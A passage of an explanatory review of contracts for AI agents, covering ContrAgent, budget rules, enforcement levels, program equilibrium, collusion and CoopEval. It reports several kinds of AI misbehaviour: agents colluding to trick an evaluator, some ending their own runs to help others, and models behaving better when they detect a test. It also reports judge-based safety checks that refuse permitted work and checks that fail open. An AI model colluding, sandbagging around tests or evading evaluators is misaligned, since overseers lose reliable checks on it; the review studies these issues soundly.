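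A count of detected violations can go up because the agent behaves worse, because the rules are stricter or because the judge is wrong. To show that contracts help, an experiment would have to find fewer violations, or less harm, in the group with contracts, using an evaluator that treats both groups alike. Bhardwaj also has a commercial interest in the method. The title page is marked "Patent pending", the paper leaves out implementation details, and the release of the software and benchmark depends on intellectual property clearance. This makes the results harder for others to check, though it doesn't make them wrong.

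Contract language such as "prohibited" and "session termination" triggered the default filter that Microsoft's cloud platform uses to screen prompts for harmful content. The filter blocked 40 to 60% of legitimate multi-turn sessions until Bhardwaj chose a weaker filter and softened the wording.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), later work by the same author, examined a catalogue of automated checks that had already shipped and passed review, and found 47 that could pass anything. Some passed when the thing they were meant to check was missing. In the data job, the test "the file contains no invalid address" would pass an empty file. Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the citation formats in its own reference list, so it never examined invented citations in unfamiliar formats.

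After repairs, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tried new kinds of damage, and the rate of wrong acceptance rose to 23.3%. They conclude that the earlier result showed only that the repairs had covered the known cases. The buyer in the data job should therefore withhold some test cases from the seller until after delivery.

### Contracts over tool calls

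*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that uses ordinary code instead of a judge model to check each tool call against the contract before the tool runs. A tool call is the model's request for software to do something, such as issue a refund.

ContrAgent uses assume-guarantee contracts, which come from the design of physical systems. An assumption A describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee G describes what the agent must do if they provide it. A session satisfies the contract if A implies G. A and G can both refer to the order of events, as in "no refund before an approval".

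In the refund example, the agent must obtain an approval, must not issue a refund before it, and must not refund more than 42 dollars. The approval arrives and the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The contract goes to FAIL and the software blocks the call, so no money moves. The agent receives a short explanation and can try again with 42 dollars. Suppose the contract also assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. Three verdicts are then possible:

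| Verdict | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | Neither side has definitely failed, though a duty may still be open | The approval has arrived and the agent has not yet issued the refund |
| FAIL | The agent has definitely broken its guarantee | The agent proposes 50 dollars |
| IDLE | The assumption has definitely failed, so the agent owes nothing | The policy service returns invalid data |

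A duty without a deadline can fail only when the session ends. For example, if a contract requires the agent to send a confirmation after each refund, the contract stays ACTIVE while the agent can still send one and changes to FAIL if the session closes first.

The verdicts restore Meyer's division of fault, since each report identifies the contract, the action and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. They are less specific than Findler and Felleisen's blame assignment because "the environment" includes the user, the tools and every other agent. An IDLE verdict therefore means that the agent was not at fault, but it doesn't identify which part of the environment was.

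Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. The agent used gemini-2.5-flash and received 40 tasks in each of seven fields. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
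| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The safety gains from the prompt and the judge model mostly came with refusals of permitted work. With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety under the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate still fell from 90% to 68%, because checks that block bad actions can't make a weak model complete its tasks.

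This is much stronger evidence than the violation counts in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, because it measures what the agents did in the end. However, SOPBench suits the method because it provides its procedures as precise sets of constraints, which Xiao and colleagues could translate into contracts. When they replayed the contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught only about 75%. Nearly all the misses came from rules the contracts did not cover. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

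Another of their tests shows how much a violation count depends on the choice of rules. On τ²-bench, a second customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a rule. The main reason was a rule against sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude broke in 97 to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed all four times with no violations was 59, 26 and 19% in the three fields. Few customers would care whether Claude broke that rule, but some might care about the other violations.

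ContrAgent cannot evaluate what the agent writes. In the data job, it could require the seller's agent to run an address check before delivery and block the delivery if the check reported errors, but it could not determine whether a free-text summary of the work was honest. It also relies on the surrounding software to report every event accurately, and a buyer has no reason to assume that a seller's system does so.

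### Dividing a budget and a job

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) addresses how much an agent may consume. Its motivating example is a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The proposed contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and stopping conditions.

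The main rule for delegation is that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents cannot add up to more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter model use, might keep 10% in reserve and divide the other 90,000 equally among three sub-agents, giving each 30,000. If their tasks differ in difficulty in the ratio 1:2:3, the sub-agents get 15,000, 30,000 and 45,000 instead. Sub-agents can also request amounts, up to a cap. If the sub-agent with 15,000 tokens finishes after using 10,000, the remaining 5,000 return to a shared pool for the others.

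Enforcement is less exact than the arithmetic. The number of tokens a model call used is available only after the call ends, so a program can refuse the next call but can't stop one midway when it exceeds the budget. Ye and Tan report no violations of the delegation rule in 50 trials, but in one of them an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. The rule limits only what a parent agent hands out, so if all three agents with 30,000 tokens each overshot by the same 40%, they would use 126,000 and exceed the total budget, including the reserve.

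In their largest experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. With a contract, they used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 they used without one. They also solved fewer problems, 52.9% against 60.0%, but in a sample this size the difference could be due to chance. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without one had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use under the contract was far below 50,000 tokens, so most of the saving probably came from limiting the rounds and reminding the agents of their budget.

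A resource contract mainly protects whoever pays for the computing. In the data job, the price is fixed at 180 dollars, so the seller bears the cost of any overrun. If the buyer paid by usage, the contract's cap on computing would protect the buyer. Neither arrangement settles who compensates the buyer when a subcontractor spoils the data. PACT tries to specify that in the contract.

In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) use contracts to divide work within a team of software agents. Each contract specifies a role, the inputs it needs and the outputs it must produce. A reviewer, for example, might need code and have to produce a review log. Their method, built on the A2A message standard, adds fixed message formats and a check before the team moves to the next stage. They compared it with MetaGPT, an existing framework for teams of agents, and used GPT-4o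 to count the failures in each run.

| Task | Model | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | GPT-4.1-nano | 256 | 92 | 64.1% |
| Short functions | DeepSeek-V3 | 112 | 34 | 69.6% |
| Whole programs | GPT-4.1-nano | 103 | 90 | 12.6% |
| Whole programs | DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 29 | 56.7% |
| Security flaws in C/C++ | GPT-4.1-nano | 78 | 56 | 28.2% |
| Security flaws in C/C++ | DeepSeek-V3 | 48 | 44 | 8.3% |
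| Security flaws in Python | GPT-4.1-nano | 38 | 20 | 47.4% |
| Security flaws in Python | DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 46 | 16.4% |

The counts fell in every row, but Mao and colleagues changed three things at once and did not test the contracts separately. Contracts should help most with unclear specifications. For GPT-4.1-nano, failures of that kind fell from 137 to 39 on short functions but only from 48 to 46 on whole programs. A contract that requires a review log may be enough for a ten-line function, but the content of the review matters much more for a whole program, and these contracts don't specify what a good review contains.

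### Asked, checked or impossible

In October 2026, Weng and colleagues published a study of what developers do in practice. It covers 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, call a language model. They found 5,017 constraints and sorted them by how strongly the program enforces them. Confidentiality in the data job illustrates these different levels of enforcement.

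| Level | How the seller's program could keep the records confidential | Share of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | It tells the model not to share them | 21.9% |
| Code-checked | It scans outgoing messages and blocks any that contain a record | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | It gives the model no tool that can send data outside | 7.6% |

A model can break a constraint stated only in its prompt, either by making a mistake or by following an instruction hidden in the data. A constraint checked by code fails only if the check has a bug. The model cannot break a constraint that is enforced by limiting its capabilities.

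Most places had code checks, so Weng and colleagues also asked whether they were the right ones. One AI agent used a functional description, without access to the code, to list what each call needed. Another extracted what the code enforced, and a third compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results, in full or in samples, with 17,428 judgments in all.

At 82% of the sites, the code checked something both before and after the call. Only 5.3% met their whole expected contract, and the median site met a third of it. Programs tended to check a reply's form and neglect its content. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" approves it. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that asks a model whether an action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty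 or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action.

Developers also rarely removed a capability when a constraint required it. Of the constraints that should have been impossible to break, they made 25% impossible to break, relied on a code check for 40%, and relied on an instruction in the prompt for 8%. In 268 cases, a program left a simple formal requirement to the prompt when code could have checked it. For instance, the prompt for the stock-market agent in TradingAgents limits it to eight indicators with exact names, but no code counts the indicators or checks their names.

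The 5.3% figure overstates the danger, because what a call "needs" is partly a matter of opinion and 83% of the 1,697 gaps had no route to a harmful effect. The rest included 60 distinct weaknesses that a bad reply could exploit, and Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of them in tests. Small code changes that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and completely removed 23 of the weaknesses. Fixing many of the others required a judgement about meaning that simple code cannot make.

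Most of these systems are open to inspection, but the buyer in the data job cannot see which level of enforcement the seller uses. The seller could offer evidence from inside its system, such as the proof that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires before each action. Without the seller's help, the buyer can also remove details the job doesn't need, such as phone numbers, before it sends the file, so that the seller's agent cannot leak them.

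## Agents that read each other's code: program equilibrium

To help buyers trust it, a seller could publish its agent's whole program. If the buyer does the same, each program can read the other before acting, and together they can serve as a contract without a court, a deposit or a payment service. Game theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s, and researchers have recently tried it with language models.

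In the standard setup, each company submits a program instead of choosing for itself whether to cooperate or defect. Each program receives the other's text as input and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither owner gains by switching to another. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, using this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine
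    cooperate
otherwise
    defect
```

Suppose both companies in the data job submit this program. The two texts match, so both cooperate and get 2 each in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If the seller submits a different program, the buyer's program defects and the seller gets at most 1. The same holds for the buyer, so neither gains by switching.

Promises exchanged beforehand would not bind the companies, but here the published program is also the one that acts. A program that would cheat has different text from one that would cooperate, so the other program can detect it before the trade. The arrangement includes no compensation for breach, and none is needed as long as each company actually runs the program it published.

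Harmless differences also count as breaches. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the copy runs. The same happens if one company writes its program in C++ and the other in Python. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that one extra space would be enough.

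Two companies could agree on an exact text in advance, but they would have to agree again after every software update. A program could instead carry a list of approved counterparties, but then someone has to decide whom to trust before the program runs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores a looser rule, under which a program cooperates with others that are similar enough to itself. Most later work has instead tried to make programs respond to what the counterparty does, regardless of how its code is written.

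### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Spaces and comments no longer matter, because they don't affect what can be proved about a program's behaviour. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

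Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, so it seems that both should fail to find one and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It concerns statements S for which a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". The theorem says that the system can then prove S itself. Let A be "the seller's FairBot cooperates" and B be "the buyer's FairBot cooperates". The argument has four steps:

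1. From the seller's code, if B is provable, then A is true. From the buyer's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
3. Step 2 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so "A and B" is provable.
4. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

A proof system cannot establish anything like step 2 for most statements. It can here because the programs act on proofs, so a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate.

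The original argument puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for programs that search only for proofs of up to k characters. If each of two programs cooperates whenever it finds such a proof that the other will cooperate, and k is large enough, then both cooperate, even if their owners wrote them independently.

A more trusting default can lead two programs to defect against each other. Suppose a company prefers a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetry to work out how two such programs behave. The trusting program is FairBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Because nothing in the programs refers to the payoffs, a valid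 proof stays valid after the swap. Two FairBots cooperate, so two trusting programs must defect.

The symmetry also settles the formerly open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets FairBot. The two must take opposite actions, and no program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and gets 3 while the trusting program gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results by computer, using about 159,000 lines of formal proof mostly written by AI agents.

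Barasz and colleagues see a serious flaw in FairBot. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. In the data job, a small buyer whose simple program always pays would get nothing from a seller running PrudentBot. This kind of conditional cooperation protects parties that can retaliate. The buyer can't, and consumer law exists largely to protect parties in that position.

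### Cooperation by simulation

Instead of proving what the other program will do, a program could run it and copy the result. Two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop with a small leap of faith:

```
with probability ε
    cooperate
otherwise
    run the other program against this one
    and do whatever it does
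```

If two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 runs. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one it simulated, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

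Whether a counterparty gains by cheating depends on ε. Suppose its program cooperates with probability q. The ε-program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other side cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The counterparty therefore expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with q, and the counterparty does best by always cooperating. If ε is above 1/2, the program gives away so much unconditional cooperation that defecting pays better. With ε at 0.05, the expected payoffs are:

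| Counterparty cooperates | Counterparty gets | Owner of the ε-program gets |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Half the time | 1.55 | 1.475 |
| Always | 2 | 2 |

The ε-program is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, its owner gets 0.95 instead of the 1 that defecting would have earned. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

The main advantage of simulation over proofs is that a program can run code that nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

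The simple version does not extend to three parties. Each program would have to simulate two others, so with ε at 0.05 every run would start 1.9 new runs on average, and the total could grow without end. Simulating just one counterparty, chosen at random, would stop the growth, but a program that saw the second party defect couldn't tell whether the defection was unprovoked or a punishment of the third. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes the depth of simulation for all of them. Each program can then simulate all the others, look back several steps and still finish.

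### Which outcomes a commitment can support

These programs make mutual cooperation stable, but the same method can stabilise many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which Cooper and colleagues restate. A set of expected payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Feasible:** the players can produce these payoffs by some choice of actions, which may include independent random choices.
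- **Individually rational:** each player gets at least its floor, meaning the most it can secure when the others do their worst to it.

In the data job, each company's floor is 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself by defecting. Both get more than that if they cooperate, at 2 each. Both also get more under a deal in which the seller always cleans every record and the buyer pays in full only 60% of the time, which gives the seller 1.2 and the buyer 2.4. Each program carries out its part if the other has the agreed text, and defects otherwise. A seller that rejects these terms gets at most 1, so it has no reason to switch. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best reply to another that does the same.

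Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a commitment folk theorem in 2010 for two-player games in which each side can bind itself conditionally on how the other side binds itself. Every feasible outcome that gives each side at least its floor payoff can again occur in equilibrium, even though either side may decline to commit. Such commitments can also take forms other than software, and Duclaux and colleagues mention company bylaws and constitutions as other rules that outsiders can read.

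In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied contracts that refer to one another. Each contract is a logical formula that can refer to itself and the other contract by code number, which gives precise meaning to terms such as "I deliver if your contract pays anyone whose contract delivers". When everybody knows the relevant facts, the result is another folk theorem. When a party has private information, such as its costs, these contracts can achieve less than a central mediator could. Critch adds that the agents in this theory are not computable, so no company could run them.

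Some of the equilibria are worse for one side than having no commitments. Suppose a large customer could flood a small seller with fake orders, which would cost the customer 5 dollars and the seller 100. Without commitments, the customer has no reason to do this, because it would only lose 5 dollars. Now suppose it publishes a program that sends the fake orders unless the seller's program pays it 40 dollars. The seller's best reply is a program that pays. If the seller's program pays only a program with this exact text, the customer can't do better by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. The seller ends up with minus 40 dollars, which is above its floor of minus 100.

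In another equilibrium, the seller's program never pays and the customer's never attacks. The folk theorem allows both equilibria and gives no reason to expect the better one. A party that can publish its program first and make sure the other side reads it has an advantage.

### What happened when people and models tried it

Programmers have held open tournaments for programs that read each other's code, with poor results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best entries in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. In a later contest that Filan entered, many programs searched the opponent's text for a phrase meaning "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it, even though a program could include the phrase and still defect.

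Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Newer models would probably do better. But these strategies were not written to mislead a reader, as a cheating seller's code would be. The test also covered only one opponent, which was harmless.

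Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs and play them against each other. A match had ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program after seeing the one its opponent had used in the previous stage, and the two programs then played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

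The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they did not earn much more than those opponents. All three types did best when paired with a cooperative agent, and cooperative agents lost only moderately to the others. The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate evolution, in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could become all cooperative or all deceptive. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely.

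This is weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they mainly reacted to past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in repeated games even if the code is secret. The experiment shows that models can write competent strategies in an open-source game, but not that reading the code made them cooperate.

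#### Strategies in plain English

Glass replaces code with ordinary language. In the open-strategy dictator game, published in August 2026, each player's strategy is a short document. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the recipient gains about five times as much from a split as the dictator loses.

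Nine strategies met in all 81 combinations, including each with itself. For six of them, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. These six included "always share" and "always take". The three that survived were all conditional:

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, unless they also share with exploiters | 59.0 |
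| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | | 48.1 |
| Always take | | 40.4 |

Chivalry and the coalition take everything from each other because the coalition punishes agents that share with exploiters, while Chivalry punishes agents that take from the generous. Both policies are meant to support cooperation, and companies that publish different policies with the same aim could end up in a similar conflict.

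GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of Claude Opus 4.6's 81 original decisions and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 78, so the results barely depend on which model is the judge. But this agreement understates the judge's influence. When two Mirrors meet, "both share" and "both take" fit their documents equally well, and the judge picks "both share", interpreting that as the author's intent. The judge also acts as an enforcer by carrying out every strategy exactly as written, so no player can publish one policy and follow another.

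#### How much the programs need to know

Real counterparties usually know something about each other without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case in November 2026, using eight small programs that included FairBot under another name. Their payoffs were slightly different, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Under full transparency they found 21 basic equilibria in three groups. One group always leads to mutual cooperation and another always leads to mutual defection. The third is a single equilibrium in which both sides cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use FairBot at least a ninth of the time. When they simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation.

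They then replaced the opponent's code with a hint, from which each program assigned probabilities to the eight possible opponents. Transparency ranges from 0, where the hint reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. Each program also had a caution level, the minimum probability it must assign to opponents worth cooperating with before it cooperates.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with hints based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 if the hints came from the structure of the code. Fully cautious programs needed full transparency to cooperate.

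The exact thresholds are specific to this set of eight programs. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which affects how FairBot plays against two of the other programs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

### Does the published program run, and can anyone read it?

All of these results assume that each party runs the program it shows the other. Suppose the seller publishes FairBot but runs a program that always defects. The buyer's program proves that FairBot would cooperate, pays, and gets nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect.

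With program equilibrium, the buyer no longer has to trust the seller's intentions, but it needs evidence of which software the seller's computer is running. Special hardware can supply some of this evidence through remote attestation, a signed report of the software that a machine has loaded.

Even a perfect match between published and running code may not help much if the agent is a language model. The code around the model might be a few thousand lines long, but the behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and a company that rents its model can't publish them. Nobody can currently prove from such weights that the agent will clean every record. Duclaux and colleagues say the main obstacle to using the theory is the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

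Simulation avoids the need for a proof but has its own problems. If the buyer ran a copy of the seller's agent on the whole file to check that it would clean all two million records, the buyer would then have the clean file and no reason to pay for it. The buyer could try a small sample instead, but a model may detect the test and behave better than it would on the real job. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters cheating only if the agent can't distinguish tests from real use.

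The approach works much better for decisions that fit into a short program. A rule that releases 180 dollars when a file passes an agreed test takes perhaps twenty lines, and either company can read it or have a tool check it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that code that agents write and submit is easier to audit than the models themselves, though they did not test formal verification. In the data job, the buyer's agent could write the payment rule, publish it and give up control of the money. This would make the buyer's promise credible, but the seller's promise to do the work would still need other support.

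### Collusion and threats

The main safety objection applies to every kind of binding promise. Hammond and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the ability to commit also strengthens collusion and threats. In the payoff table, "cooperate" only means doing what benefits the other player, which for two sellers can mean keeping prices high. The extortion example above also works only if the victim believes the commitment.

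Collusion is a particular problem when one agent is supposed to check another. In the data job, the auditor's agent and the seller's agent could both profit if the auditor passed a bad file and the seller shared the payment. The buyer has some protection because each agent might be tempted to report the other, but a pair of programs that made the bargain stable would remove that temptation. Duclaux and colleagues have this kind of case in mind and treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as the failure. After the tournament, Filan noticed that its rules had also left room for a small case of collusion. Each person could enter three programs, and there was a betting market on the winner, so an entrant could have written two programs that cooperated only with the third and then bet on the third.

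One reply is that agents can collude without a contract, as pricing agents can. Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports of an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. This shows that banning contracts would not be enough to prevent collusion, but it does not justify making collusion more stable.

A better reply is to control who can read whom. The buyer and seller could see each other's payment rules while the auditor and the seller learn as little as possible about each other. The transparency thresholds support this in principle, but it may be hard to do, since at moderate caution a transparency of 0.07 to 0.14 was enough for full cooperation. Two agents that run on the same model may be that transparent to each other from the start.

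Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's third suggestion is that regulators and security teams inspect the programs. A price-fixing agreement written in published code would be easy to prosecute, so colluding sellers would exchange their programs privately. Inspection therefore works only where agents have to register their code or trade through a platform that keeps it.

A party can protect itself against threats by committing to never paying. If the small seller's program ignores all demands and the large customer reads it in time, the customer can see that sending fake orders would cost it 5 dollars and gain it nothing. This works for a seller that commits first and can survive an attack by someone who did not read its program or did not believe it. If both parties rush to commit first, each may publish a threat and then have to carry it out.

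The most practical safeguard is a third party that can refuse to carry out an agreement. Courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements or extortion, and a payment service could reject such terms before it accepts a deposit. When two programs enforce their own agreement, no third party can refuse.

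## Enforceable payments in social dilemmas: CoopEval and its forerunners

A third party can carry out an agreement as well as refuse to. In the simplest case, two companies agree in advance that whichever one defects will pay the other, and the third party, which controls the money, makes the transfer, so neither company has to read the other's code.

### How a payment clause changes the game

In the prisoner's dilemma from the data job, a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other side with 0. Suppose the companies add one clause, under which a lone defector pays t to the party that cooperated. With t = 1.5, the payoffs (the seller's first) become:

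| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Seller defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer cooperates, the seller gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the buyer defects, the seller gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant choice for the seller and, by symmetry, for the buyer. The same holds for any t above 1, because defecting against a cooperator then brings 3 − t, which is less than 2, and cooperating with a defector brings t, which is more than 1.

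A fine has the same threshold but takes value away from the pair, while the clause only moves value between them and leaves the total in each cell unchanged. The clause also insures a company against cooperating with a cheat, since it then ends up with 1.5 instead of 0. If breaches sometimes go unnoticed, t has to be larger, a problem that PACT takes up.

### A theorem from 2022

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extends this idea to Markov games, in which agents act step by step and their actions change the setting. Cars meeting at a junction are one example. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what happens. The others accept or reject it, and an accepted contract is binding.

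The theorem's two main conditions are that every agent can observe the full state of the game and that the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. Under these conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning it produces the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out bluffs, such as a seller threatening to reject any contract that gives it less than 2 when rejection would leave it with 1. If offered 1.1, the seller would do better to accept.

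The data job shows why the result holds. If the buyer makes the proposal and the seller rejects it, both defect and get 1 each. The buyer therefore proposes a contract under which a company that defects alone must make a heavy payment, and the seller pays the buyer a fee of 0.9 when both cooperate. The seller accepts because it gets 1.1 instead of 1, and the buyer gets 2.9. If the two companies together got less than 4, the most they can produce, the buyer could gain by proposing a contract that produces 4, giving the seller slightly more than before and keeping the rest. So they cannot get less than 4 in equilibrium.

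The same reasoning gives the proposer nearly all of the gain. The buyer can raise the fee towards 1, at which point the seller is no better off than without a contract. A "socially optimal" outcome maximizes the total but can split it very unevenly, so who gets to propose matters a great deal to a company.

Agents cannot breach a contract in this model. An agent that takes a penalised action pays the penalty, much as a party to Sandholm and Lesser's levelled commitment contract can pay to withdraw.

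The agents in the experiments were reinforcement learners, programs that learn one game by trial and error. They played single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Contracts reduced the dilemmas, but the learners had trouble exploring them. A learner can judge a contract only once it knows how everyone behaves under it, and early in training the agents still play badly. In the journal version, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a special training method. They also proved that a wider choice of contracts raises the total reward even when agents see only part of the game's state.

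These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. A language model can read and reason about a contract it has never seen without thousands of practice rounds, though not necessarily well.

### CoopEval's test of language models

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. They described it as the first comparison of several ways to support cooperation among language models, and they used four games to make it.

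| Game | What the players decide | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate | 2 each | 1 each |
| Public goods | Whether each of three players puts 1 unit into a pool, which grows by half and goes to all three equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Traveller's dilemma | Which price from 2 to 5 each of two sellers sets; the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2 | 5 each | 2 each |
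| Trust game | Whether an investor entrusts 4 more dollars to a partner who quadruples the money, and whether the partner shares the proceeds | 10 each | 4 each |

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts gave each model the goal of maximising its own points, labelled the actions neutrally (A0, A1) and did not name the game. Every combination of models played three times, and each model made 8,586 decisions, more than 50,000 in total.

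In the contract condition, a game had four steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract by writing a whole number next to each action. A positive number is what a player receives from the others for taking that action, and a negative number is what it pays them.
2. The models vote on the proposals and can approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.
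3. Each model decides whether to sign. The contract applies only if all of them do.
4. The models choose their actions, and the payments change their scores.

Mediation used the same process of proposing and voting, but the models designed a mediator, a program that plays for anyone who delegates a move to it. A good mediator cooperates when everyone delegates and defects when only some do. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, players met new partners each round and saw each partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

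The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff if all models defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate. The figures for single games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

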